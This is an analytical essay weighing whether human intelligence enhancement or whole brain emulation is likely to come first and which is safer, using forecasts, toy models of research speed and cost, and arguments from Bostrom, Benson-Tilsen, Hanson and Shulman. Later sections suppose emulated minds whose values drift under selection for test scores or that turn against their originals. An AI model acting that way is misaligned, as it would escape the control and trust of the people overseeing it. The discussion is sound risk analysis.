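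Recent AI progress gives some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months is too short a period to tell us much about the accuracy of forecasts for 2040.

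### The timetables side by side

The table's date for strong enhancement is the earlier estimate for iterated embryo selection, which starts from Metaculus's median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from a stem-cell-derived egg or sperm.

| Milestone | Earliest plausible date | Central estimate | Who and when | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gains from training | Already here | About 1–5 IQ points per extra school year | Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018 | Higher scores partly reflect better thinking |
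| Strong enhancement | Late 2060s | No established estimate | Metaculus for the 2033 birth; the rest is arithmetic | Iterated selection works and is legal; no method for adults arrives sooner |
| Human emulation that can learn | Late 2040s | 2064 (Sandberg); 2073 (Metaculus) | Schons, Asimov Press, 2026; Sandberg, 2014; Metaculus, undated snapshot | Small-brain emulation succeeds first; Schons's date may refer to a model that cannot learn |
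| AGI | 2027 | About 2028 (AI Futures Project); 2040 (Erdil) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026; Patel, November 2026 | No long pause; each forecast uses a different milestone |

Even Schons's optimistic date for emulation, the late 2040s, is later than Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. That median leaves an even chance of a later date, so emulation could still come before AGI, but emulation would probably have to arrive close to its most optimistic schedule.

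The order of emulation and strong enhancement is much less certain. Sandberg's median date for emulation is 2064, only a few years before the late 2060s date for strong enhancement, and both dates could easily be wrong by twenty years. Emulation seems somewhat more likely to come first, because its date is a median while the enhancement date assumes that several things go well.

### How the threshold changes the answer

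A lower threshold for enhancement could reverse that order. Children selected as embryos in 2030 would start research careers in about 2055, and widespread selection might add several thousand Americans a year with IQs above 145. If that counts as strong enhancement, it would probably arrive at about the same time as a human emulation, or a little before. Benson-Tilsen's target of many people seven standard deviations above average would probably take much longer.

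When emulation arrives also depends on how it is defined. Under a loose definition, a well-tested emulation of a fruit fly would count, and that could arrive by the early 2030s. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses a strict definition, a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long periods. A human model that talks sensibly for five minutes and then forgets the conversation would not meet it. The paper also points out that partial emulations have to come first.

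Another possible threshold is when either technology changes how much research a society can do. Emulation may have an advantage here, because operators could copy a successful emulation at once, and the thousandth could soon follow the first. If the price of computing halved every three years, the cost of an hour of an emulated person's thinking would fall from $8,000–$40,000 today to about $50–$250 by 2048. So if neuroscience delays emulation, the hardware may be cheap by the time emulation arrives.

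Sandberg's model shows the same effect. In runs where hardware was the last technology to be ready, $1 million could pay for one emulation at most, while in some runs where neuroscience came last it could pay for billions. There was also plenty of warning when hardware came last, because researchers could emulate small animals years before they could afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough might come when most people thought the field had stalled. At the Foresight workshop, Hanson expected the transition to an emulation economy to take less than a decade.

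Enhancement through embryos would spread more slowly, because any expansion of a programme would take about 25 years to produce more researchers.

### What could reverse the order

A method that worked on adults, such as a brain implant that greatly improved reasoning, would most increase the chance that strong enhancement comes first. No experiment has come close to this, but a large gain in healthy volunteers in the 2030s would suggest that enhancement will arrive before emulation. Faster progress with stem-cell eggs would help less, because the children would still have to grow up. Even if the first child from such an egg were born in 2033 and iterated selection were already safe, the first adults it produced would arrive in about 2058.

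Emulation could also fall behind if the brain proves harder to model than advocates hope. Schons warns that scientists might need hundreds of molecular labels to predict a neuron's activity, instead of a few. The present limit is about 20 proteins per sample, so this could require new scanning methods as well as more money. Failure with small animals would be an early sign. If nobody has a fly or zebrafish emulation that learns by about 2035, Schons's condition for the later dates will not have been met, and a human emulation in the 2040s will look very unlikely.

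Success with small animals could bring emulation forward. Schons thinks that about $100 million would pay for scans and recordings of several insect or fish brains, as well as work on plasticity. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), such a project would help show which brain structures a model needs and how much it improves with more data. The next test would be the mouse. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. A mouse emulation that remembered a new maze the next day would be much stronger evidence than the diagram.

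Money and law could matter as much as science. According to the 2026 memo, spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer but is unlikely before AGI. A widespread ban on iterated selection would delay strong enhancement even if the technique worked, while public funding for it would bring strong enhancement sooner. AI that took over much of the research would probably help emulation more, because it could speed up tracing and modelling but could not make a child reach 25 any sooner.

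## What is the case for improving human thinking first?

Present forecasts put human emulation slightly ahead of strong enhancement, so people who want enhancement first are asking society to change the likely order. Bostrom's main reason for wanting enhancement first is that more competent people would be in charge when superintelligent machines arrived. He did not expect enhanced people to keep up with the machines. In The Conversation, he proposed improving institutions as well as human biology.

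Bostrom and most later writers were mainly concerned with AI, but the argument also applies to emulation. It has three premises:

1. Emulation will raise technical and political problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo.
2. People who think better would handle those problems better.
3. Enhancement is the safer change to make first, because it starts from a working human brain and alters it gradually.

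### Why abler people might do better

If engineers emulate the tax accountant and she passes every test in her first month, somebody still has to judge whether she will be herself in five years, and decide whether her employer may run 10,000 copies of her and whether each copy can vote. Some of these decisions would be hard to reverse, because a firm with 10,000 copies at work would lobby to keep them, and the copies might lobby to keep running.

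In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) defends the view that more capable people would cope better with dangerous technology. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk.) One argument uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose a bias towards the status quo. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if everyone became less intelligent. Someone who also denies that more intelligence would make it safer must believe that today's level happens to be about the safest possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

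Benson-Tilsen doesn't call this a proof, and has since suggested a counterargument. Courts, regulators and habits of public debate have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in human ability might disrupt them even if the new level were better in itself. This objection applies more to a sudden jump of 50 IQ points than to slow improvement through schooling.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. The gap widens when people get only one attempt, because they have to work out the answer in advance instead of learning from failure. Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter* reproduces an interview in which Bostrom made a similar point. He said that if people were smarter, their progress might look less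 like a billion monkeys at typewriters and more like "the work of insight and purpose", so they might foresee and avoid some hazards.

The best-known advocate of enhancement as a response to AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky thinks governments would first have to delay AGI, and very able people would then use the time to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen cites Yudkowsky's support as one reason to favour enhancement, so their views should not count as independent evidence.

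### Starting from a working brain

Methods for enhancing people modify a brain that already works, whereas engineers building an emulation would have to get a mind running from nothing. Benson-Tilsen therefore calls emulation a "0-to-1 move" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*.

Benson-Tilsen mainly worries that an emulation's values might differ from those of the person it copies. Much of human motivation depends on structures below the cortex. These vary more from place to place than the cortex does, so they would take more work to model accurately. A team in a hurry might get the cortex right, fill in the rest with whatever made the program run, and produce a mind that reasons well but cares about the wrong things. The skull also limits the size of an enhanced brain, while the operator of an emulation could keep adding hardware.

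How gradual enhancement would be depends on the method. A school can drop a new course the next term, but a clinic that makes a mistake with an embryo may not find out for twenty years, and by then thousands of other children may have the same problem. Raising a child's IQ 50 points above what it would have been is also a large change with unknown results. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a list of objections to enhancement, Benson-Tilsen notes that nobody understands the extremes of human ability well enough to predict what such people would be like. The safety advantage is therefore clearest for training, which has the smallest effects.

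### What if enhancement speeds up everything?

More capable people would also build emulations and AI faster, as Bostrom accepts. If they reached the danger sooner, they might be no better prepared for it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything by the same factor. It would change only the dates of events. Enhancement could change outcomes because it would speed up some processes more than others. For example, research might go twice as fast while children grew up, governments served their terms and courts decided cases at the usual pace.

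Bostrom distinguishes problems that depend mainly on insight from those that depend mainly on time and experience. He thinks controlling a superintelligent machine depends unusually heavily on exceptional thinking and leaves little room for trial and error. Building AI or an emulation instead requires a long series of experiments, and a less brilliant team can often make up for its limits by running more of them. Improving human thinking should therefore speed up work on control more than work on building the machines. Bostrom adds that people need foresight to see why control matters, so a more capable society is more likely to work on it.

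Emulation would raise some problems that mostly need insight, such as designing a test to distinguish a faithful copy from a good imitation, and others that mostly need time. Finding out whether emulated people stay sane for decades would take years, although a copy running at five times human speed would live through ten years in two. A clever lawyer could draft a law on copying people in a month, but judges would need real cases to interpret it and voters would need time to get used to the idea. Rival governments learn to trust each other by keeping agreements for years. If enhancement brought emulation forward by seven years, people would have seven fewer years to learn the things that can only be learned over time.

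### A model of research speed

The following model shows how large these effects could be. Its numbers are illustrative and are not forecasts. Suppose emulation needs T more years of research at today's pace, and that from year d onwards enhancement multiplies the speed of research by m. By year d, researchers have done d years' worth of the work. They do the remaining T − d at the faster pace, so emulation arrives in year

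d + (T − d)/m.

Let T be 40. If better training makes research 5% faster from year 5, emulation arrives in year 5 + 35/1.05, or about 38.3. If strong enhancement doubles the speed of research from year 25, emulation arrives in year 25 + 15/2 = 32.5. Starting in year 25 allows time for enhanced children to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) considered this delay the biggest obstacle to using enhancement against the risks of AI.

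Enhancement also uses up money and scientists that could have gone to emulation. Suppose a fifth of the effort on emulation goes to enhancement until year d. By then researchers have done only 0.8d years' worth of work, and emulation arrives in year

d + (T − 0.8d)/m.

| Enhancement | Starts in year | Speed of research | Emulation arrives in year | With a fifth of effort diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
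| None | – | 1 | 40 | – |
| Training | 5 | 1.05 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Strong | 25 | 2 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Strong, but late | 35 | 2 | 37.5 | 41 |

With training, or with strong enhancement from year 25, research speeds up enough to more than make up for the diverted effort, and emulation still arrives before year 40. Just to make up for that effort, training would have to speed up research by at least 3%, and strong enhancement from year 25 would have to speed it up by a third. If strong enhancement arrives only in year 35, even doubling the speed of research can't make up for the work that researchers gave up to get it.

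Nobody knows what value of m to use. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, suggested that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) quotes another of his calculations, in which a 1% improvement in thinking would hardly be noticeable in one person but, across all of the world's 10 million scientists, would speed up science by about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. By the same reasoning, a 5% gain would be equivalent to adding 500,000 scientists. No study shows how many IQ points, or what kind of course, would make scientists 5% more productive.

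The model also treats all research as thinking. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part takes. If thinking takes half of an emulation project's time and waiting for cells to grow or microscopes to finish takes the other half, people who think twice as fast will complete the project in three quarters of the time. In that case m is 1.33 and emulation arrives in about year 36. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen applies the same rule to an imaginary room where time passes faster, and finds surprisingly few scientific uses for it.

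### How much preparation would be done in time?

People who want enhancement first want the world to be better prepared for emulation, not for emulation to arrive sooner. The model can be extended to cover preparation, meaning all the work on testing emulations, making them safe and writing laws for them. With no enhancement, the world does 40 years' worth of this work before emulation arrives in year 40.

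If strong enhancement doubles the speed of both preparation and emulation research, people will have done 25 + 7.5 × 2 = 40 years' worth of preparation by year 32.5. That is the same amount as without enhancement, but with 7.5 fewer years to learn from experience. Diverting a fifth of the emulation effort raises the total to 45 years' worth, but only because it slows emulation. It would add the same five years if the enhancement programme failed completely.

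The result changes if the two kinds of work speed up by different amounts. If preparation doubles in speed while emulation research goes 1.5 times as fast, emulation arrives in year 35, after 45 years' worth of preparation. If the speeds are swapped, emulation arrives in year 32.5, after about 36 years' worth. Enhancement can therefore make the world better or worse prepared, depending on which kind of work gains more from more capable people.

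This arithmetic fails if a problem is too hard for anyone now alive, as Benson-Tilsen believes alignment is, because it assumes that more years can always make up for less ability. Ten years of work by much abler people might solve such a problem even though another 40 years of work at today's level wouldn't.

### Would dangerous research gain more?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, predicted in an online exchange with Benson-Tilsen that enhanced people would do better research both on alignment and on making AI more powerful, leaving the world in about the same position. He added that even enhanced people would need calendar time and experimental data, so slow projects such as mapping brains should start now.

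Benson-Tilsen's own list of objections, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, goes further. Benson-Tilsen wrote it as an exercise in serious doubt and doesn't accept everything in it, though some of the points gave "some real pause". One is that AI capabilities research can use extra people much more easily than alignment research can. Capabilities researchers can run experiments and quickly see what works, and a new training method can be combined with dozens of existing designs. Alignment researchers can't yet examine the systems that worry them most, and each newcomer has to learn why many obvious ideas fail before having much chance of finding a better one.

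Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen agree that experiments are of limited use in making superintelligent AI safe, but they draw opposite lessons. Bostrom infers that brilliance matters more in safety work. Benson-Tilsen objects that an extra person of merely good ability achieves less in safety work than in capabilities research. Both could be right. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment would benefit most from extraordinarily able people, whereas capabilities research would also benefit from many people who are somewhat more able than before. This weakens the case for training, and for embryo selection at its present strength, because they would mostly produce the second group.

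Regulation might also fall behind. People who want to restrict a technology have to explain the danger to legislators, wait for the public to absorb it, and negotiate with other governments. Most of this work is slow and doesn't depend on new ideas, and most of the people who have to be persuaded would not be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible result to tax evasion, where evaders can get too far ahead of enforcers.

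Yudkowsky raised a similar concern about economic growth in 2013. He thought faster growth would make AI more dangerous, because a large workforce can divide up the job of building AI more easily than the job of making it safe. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, expected cognitive enhancement to do harm for largely the same reason. Yudkowsky's support for enhancement is compatible with the earlier argument because it assumes that governments have already delayed AGI. Without that delay, the argument counts against enhancement.

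Benson-Tilsen replies that more capable AI researchers would realize sooner that they were building something lethal, and that few of them want to die. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings against AGI as ignorance if they came from a large number of obviously more capable people. And a world with millions of extra geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to risk building AGI. *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* adds that visibly fast progress in enhancement might weaken the motive for AGI before any of the enhanced children had grown up.

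These replies depend on how people would behave, and present behaviour isn't encouraging. Benson-Tilsen concedes that talented people keep joining the largest AI projects despite years of public warnings. A critic of the idea that enhancement would make AGI less attractive pointed out that companies are building AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper than any genius and available sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans.

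The objection is weaker for emulation. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes blue-sky AI research, which someone can do with an ordinary computer and a good idea, from work that requires huge amounts of money and equipment. Extra brainpower speeds up such expensive work less, and governments can regulate such work more easily. Most of an emulation project would be expensive work, with thousands of microscopes to scan the brain and thousands of chips to run the emulation. The main exception is working out the rules of plasticity, where a good theory might save years of measurement. So enhancement would probably improve the world's preparation for emulation even if it didn't improve its preparation for AI.

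### Ability without wisdom

Part of Benson-Tilsen's list concerns the gap between ability and judgement. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be dangerous without an adult's self-control as well. Enhancement that targets IQ, because IQ is easy to measure, might similarly increase ability without judgement in a civilisation that is already careless with powerful technology.

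A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* offered rough evidence that intelligence does little for strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and said that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, even now that everyone has heard of AI. A later estimate in the same discussion was several million lower, which doesn't affect the argument. The evidence is weak, because some of these people may have considered the danger and disagreed about it, and most have jobs and families to think about.

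Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably takes high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has yet identified. More intelligence would still help people who have those traits a lot, but it is a poor substitute for them. On this view enhancement is still valuable, but so are good parenting and a culture that encourages careful thought, and without them a society could spend decades producing brilliant people who repeat past mistakes more quickly.

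*The case for radically enhancing humanity* cites a more hopeful argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has suggested that rising IQs helped reduce violence in the later twentieth century. Pinker argues that abstract reasoning helps people see things from a stranger's point of view. But violence and test scores have many causes, and part of the rise in scores, known as the Flynn effect, probably reflects skill at taking tests. The essay also concedes that a lack of intelligence isn't what makes a terrorist who wants to destroy civilisation dangerous, and enhancement would make such a person more dangerous.

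This objection is weaker against training than against genetic methods. Another commenter thought wisdom was easier to teach than other forms of intelligence but harder to measure, because it has no test comparable to an IQ test. The experiments on reducing bias give some support to the idea that wisdom can be taught, but no one has shown that such training improves decisions about an unprecedented technology.

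### Are the gains from training too small?

A year of schooling adds a few IQ points at most, and brain training adds almost nothing to general ability. If those are the only gains available, improving human thinking first may not change much.

Training has a practical advantage, however, because governments can choose whom to train. Benson-Tilsen assumes that any genetic method would have to be open to everyone, for moral and political reasons, so it would help reckless researchers as well as careful ones. A government could teach forecasting to the officials who will license emulations and not to the companies applying for licences, and few people would object. In the model, emulation would then still arrive in year 40, but a 5% gain from year 5 would give the officials 5 + 35 × 1.05 = 41.75 years' worth of preparation instead of 40.

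That is still a small gain, and the 5% is a guess. The better argument for training is that the quality of a few decisions may matter more than the amount of research behind them. An official who remembers to ask how often similar safety tests have failed might stop a bad licence from being granted, and one such case would justify the cost of the course. But relying on this kind of luck is a much less ambitious strategy than the one Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen have in mind.

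### The cost of waiting

Putting enhancement first could also delay emulation, and delay has downsides. Bostrom's book distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which come with a particular transition. The chance of nuclear war is a state risk. If it were 0.5% a year, waiting ten more years would add nearly five percentage points to the total chance of war. That would count against waiting only if emulation reduced the chance of war, and emulation could just as well increase it.

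Delay would also be bad for people who are already old or ill. *Superintelligence 27* notes that someone who cares mainly about people now alive has reason to favour speed, since advanced technology might save some of them. Bostrom has given this argument more weight since 2014. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a working paper in which he argues mathematically that moving quickly but cautiously towards superintelligence would best serve existing people. Around 60 million people die each year, and a plan that begins with embryos in 2030 would do little for most of those who die before 2055.

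Enhancement by itself doesn't require anyone to wait. In most of the model's cases, emulation arrives sooner with enhancement than without it, even after researchers have given up a fifth of their effort. People would have to wait if emulation were ready first and governments held it back until the enhanced children had grown up. Sandberg's forecasts leave a real chance that emulation will be ready first. The ban would have to last ten or twenty years, and every country with the microscopes and computers needed for emulation would have to keep to it.

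## What is the case for building emulations first?

Embryo selection takes about 25 years to produce a researcher, whereas an emulation of an able adult could start working or studying on the day it first ran. Supporters argue that emulation would be a quicker way for society to get more good thinking, and an easier one to check. Many also think a copied person would be a relatively safe kind of powerful new mind.

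### A familiar kind of mind

*Whole brain emulation*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists several claimed advantages, adapted from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An emulation would probably start with the motives of the brain it copied. If the tax accountant loved her children and hated cheating clients, her emulation should too. People also have long experience of judging other people, so they might notice that the emulation was lying or becoming unstable sooner than with an unfamiliar kind of AI.

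Her operators could also pause her, save her state every night and record the activity of any simulated neuron, none of which an employer can do with a living person. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests repeatedly testing an emulation from the same saved state until its operators know how it behaves in a particular role. Salamon adds that moral objections might rule this out. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk argues against expecting emulations to be more trustworthy than AI, on the grounds that researchers can already see far more of what happens inside language models and will have put much more effort into designing and testing them.

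Emulation might also give more warning than other kinds of AI, because researchers would probably emulate a worm, a fly and a mouse before a person. Lawmakers could start work once a mouse emulation worked, with a rough idea of what they were regulating. But the warning could be short if neuroscience is the last obstacle, as in some runs of Sandberg's model.

### Finding out sooner whether it worked

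Emulation researchers could find and correct mistakes faster than clinics that select embryos, which have to wait decades to see the abilities of the resulting adults. A team could teach a mouse a maze, scan its brain and test whether the emulated mouse knew the way. If it didn't, they could change the model and try again. The 2026 memo predicts that each round of corrections will take weeks or months once advanced AI can do the analysis.

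*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that includes Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart, discusses a quicker test with organoids, which are tiny lab-grown clumps of human neurons. Researchers could record a living organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan produced the same activity. However, an organoid has no behaviour to test, whereas with a worm, researchers could at least test whether it remembered where it had learned to find food. The dialogue also warns that a team might keep adjusting a model until it fitted the data, without noticing that the model left out something important.

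Quick tests are best at finding faults that show up quickly. Checking that an emulated person stays sane for ten years would take two years at five times human speed, which is still much less time than a child needs to grow up.

### Paying for training once

Schools have to teach every student from the beginning. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, points out that an emulation's owners could train it once and then make millions of copies, all with the same skills. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the example of a lawyer and describes what a trained emulation would cost to hire in a competitive market:

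wage = cost of running one copy + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium.

The premium is whatever it takes to get at least two suitable emulations to compete for that kind of job.

Suppose a project needs experts in testing emulations, and the training takes ten years. At five times human speed, one emulation would finish in two years, or 17,520 hours. At the memo's estimated running cost of $40,000 an hour, the training would cost about $700 million. At ordinary human speed, it would cost $3.5 billion, because in the memo's design an hour of computer time costs the same at any speed up to about five times human speed. Memory is the main expense in that design, and AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a faster emulation needs more computing power but about the same amount of memory.

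After the training, each copy costs about $350 million a year to run.

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | First year's running cost per copy | Total per copy | Total for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 million | $350 million | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 10 | $70 million | $350 million | $420 million | $4.2 billion |
| 100 | $7 million | $350 million | $357 million | $36 billion |
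| 1,000 | $0.7 million | $350 million | $351 million | $351 billion |

At 100 copies, training adds almost nothing to the cost of each copy, so making more saves very little because each copy's running cost stays the same. A thousand copies would also need 20 million H100 chips, half of the memo's forecast of 40 million H100s or equivalent worldwide at the end of 2026. The memo's running cost estimate ranges from $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and using the low or high end would halve or double every dollar figure in the table.

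At these prices nobody would use emulations for ordinary work, since the memo estimates that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour and an emulation at least $8,000. But if the price of computing halved every three years until 2048, the ten years of training would cost about $4.3 million and each copy about $2.2 million a year. A thousand trained experts, each thinking at five times human speed, would then cost about $2.2 billion a year, which a large government research programme could afford. Copying trained experts therefore can't make emulation economical without much cheaper hardware.

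### Comparing teaching methods on identical students

Researchers could also use copies to test which kinds of training work. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* argues that social science makes slow progress partly because researchers can rarely run true experiments or make clean comparisons. People who choose to meditate, for example, differ in many ways from people who don't. With emulations, researchers could have one of two identical copies meditate and then compare it with the other.

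Such experiments could need far fewer subjects. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about

16 × (spread of scores ÷ size of the effect)²

subjects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If a course raises scores by 0.2 SD, an ordinary trial needs about 400 people per group. If copies of one emulation varied only a fifth as much as people do, 16 per group would be enough. But even a one-month course would take six days at five times human speed and cost nearly $6 million per copy, or about $184 million for all 32. It would be far cheaper to recruit 800 people.

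Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines this on a much larger scale. Operators would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, start the next round from the best performers, and delete the rest. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* describes a gentler version, in which people copy themselves hundreds of times to try different ways of learning a skill. The most successful copy is copied again, and the others could retire to a slow virtual life that is cheap to run. In the memo's design, slowing retired copies down would save little, because each would still take up as much memory.

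Some of the methods found this way would work only for the person who was copied. Shulman expects others to work for unrelated emulations, and those might work for living people too. Emulation could then lead to better training for everyone, which researchers have struggled to find by experimenting on schoolchildren and volunteers. Researchers would have to test each method on living people before relying on it.

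### What extra speed can and can't do

Gwern's essay on time dilation describes an imaginary room where a year passes for every day outside. Researchers inside can't send an email or order a spare part, and nobody can tell them they are on the wrong track. They also age while inside, so a person who used the room to earn a dozen PhDs would spend the best years of their life there.

An emulation would avoid many of these problems. It could stay in contact with the outside world, do something else while it waited for a reply, and use power stations and factories that other people run. It also wouldn't age biologically, so it would have time for the dozen PhDs. Mental ageing might still be a problem. Hanson told io9 that minds probably become less adaptable with experience, which might limit an emulation's useful career to a few centuries.

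Running the emulation faster would not shorten the parts of its training that depend on the outside world. If half of the ten-year course involved laboratory experiments or conversations with living people, that half would still take five years. The other half would take one year, so the whole course would take six years instead of two. If the emulation ran throughout, the cost would rise from $700 million to $2.1 billion. Its operators could save money by storing it on disk during long waits and using the chips for something else.

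Some arguments for emulation assume much greater speeds. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. At the memo's limit of about five times human speed, they would have 20 years, which could still be very useful to a capable team but is a far smaller advantage than Salamon describes.

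### Societies of copies

Shulman and Hanson both think that cheap emulations would transform society, but they disagree about how closely the copies would work together. Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the sake of the group. Such a group could save one member at the moment when she was most alert, start a fresh copy of her for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. (Whether anyone may treat copies this way depends on their moral standing.)

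The same method could keep the group's values stable. If operators replaced every copy with the original saved version after a short period of work, no copy would have time to develop different loyalties. Shulman suggests that rival countries could use such copies to enforce a treaty. Each country would contribute inspectors to joint teams, and any inspector could raise the alarm. Replacing the inspectors regularly would stop them from carrying military secrets home. But a dictator could staff a police force with identical loyal copies. A superorganism might also be more willing to start a nuclear war, because it could lose 90% of its members and replace them.

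Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits of cooperation without the drawbacks of making everyone share the same values. He adds that copies learn different things in different jobs, and there may be no easy way to combine that learning in one mind. A group that keeps going back to one saved version would therefore innovate less. Operators would have to choose between copies whose values never change and copies that learn from their work. Hanson agrees, however, that copies of one intensively trained emulation would do a range of related jobs, which is enough to support the economic argument about training.

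Hanson expects emulations to make the economy grow extremely fast, because factories could produce workers as well as machines. He thinks the world economy might double every month instead of about every 15 years, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Most workers might be copies of a few hundred people whom firms had chosen for their ability and diligence. Wages would fall close to the cost of their hardware, and living humans would need income from property or investments.

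This could happen only if hardware became very cheap and factories could build it very quickly. The world's 40 million chips would support just 2,000 emulations. Hanson also assumed that no other machines could do the work. He told io9 that, at the pace of progress AI researchers had reported to him, machines would need two to four centuries to match people at most tasks. AI has since advanced far faster. Hanson's account is therefore most useful as a description of what emulations might do if AI had stalled or governments had stopped it.

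### Would the copy be sane and trustworthy?

The 2026 memo warns that scanning someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane", because slightly wrong plasticity rules could act like a drug. Such errors might put an emulation into states that no living brain could reach.

Supporters can reply that the operators would test the first copy thoroughly and make more only if it was healthy. The ten-year course would be a good test, since the emulation would have to learn and remember throughout. But if a fault appeared only in the fifteenth year, it would probably appear in all 1,000 copies. A thousand human graduates have different weaknesses, and some of them would notice mistakes that others missed. A careful project would therefore train several different people, even though it would have to pay for a course for each one.

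Even a perfect copy of a person could be unsafe to trust with power. 80,000 Hours notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not last in a strange digital environment. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a faster emulation as evidence that a more capable mind can share a less capable one's aims, but accepts that the emulation might turn against the original if mistreated. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* doubts that an emulation and its original would agree for long, because the commenter's own values have changed over the past ten years. The emulation on the ten-year course would go through that much change in two years of outside time.

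Choosing carefully whom to emulate would help, and so would regularly comparing each emulation with a saved earlier version. A project could also emulate many different people, so that the trustworthy ones could restrain the others. That protection would weaken if competition left copies of only a few hundred people, as Hanson expects.

### Making emulations more intelligent

Operators might also go beyond training. Shulman describes altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might improve it. Operators could copy the improved versions and repeat the process, much as breeders do, except that each round might take weeks instead of a generation.

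The danger is that the operators would be selecting for test scores. Suppose one change makes an emulation 2% better at solving problems and slightly less concerned about other people. The test measures only the first effect, so the operators keep the change. After 50 similar rounds, the emulation would be about 2.7 times as good at solving problems and might have very little concern for others left, even though nobody intended this and no single round looked alarming.

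The people who take part might make the problem worse, because they are unlikely to be especially cautious. Early scans would destroy the brain, so they would attract volunteers who are unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who agreed to keep altering copies of themselves would also have to accept producing many damaged ones.

Operators could reduce the risk by testing for values as well as ability and leaving long gaps between rounds. During the gaps, the improved emulations could look for changes in themselves and work out how to prevent further ones. Operators could also stop after a modest improvement and use the extra ability to find a safer method. Salamon still thinks emulation would probably improve the chances of a good outcome, but warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast".

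These precautions all take time, and Shulman expects firms that delay to lose out to competitors. If a risky change made workers more productive, firms that refused to use it might be unable to pay for their hardware. Ordinary training would change an emulation's values much less than repeated editing, but firms would have little reason to limit themselves to training unless the law held their competitors to the same limit.

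## Could emulation research make the overall risk worse?

Emulation research might stop partway, after producing knowledge of the brain that AI developers can use to build something less predictable than a copied human. The arguments for emulation depend on the research going on to produce an emulated person. Even if it did, AGI could still follow, so society would face two dangerous changes instead of one.

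### How the spillover would happen

Suppose a project tries to emulate the tax accountant. For her copy to learn next year's tax code, the scientists must understand the rules of plasticity, which are part of what makes any brain intelligent.

Scientists will discover how the brain works a piece at a time. One team might work out how the brain remembers an event after a single exposure, years before anyone can model the circuits behind a person's love for her children. An AI company could then learn the method from a published paper or a new hire, and try it in a program that otherwise has nothing in common with a person. If it works, the company will have neuromorphic AI before the emulation project has emulated a person.

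The company also has the easier task, because it needs only the parts that make its program more capable and can use ordinary engineering for the rest. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation requires more detail and presumably more computing power. The company would therefore benefit more than the project from a discovery about how brains learn, but less from a faster microscope.

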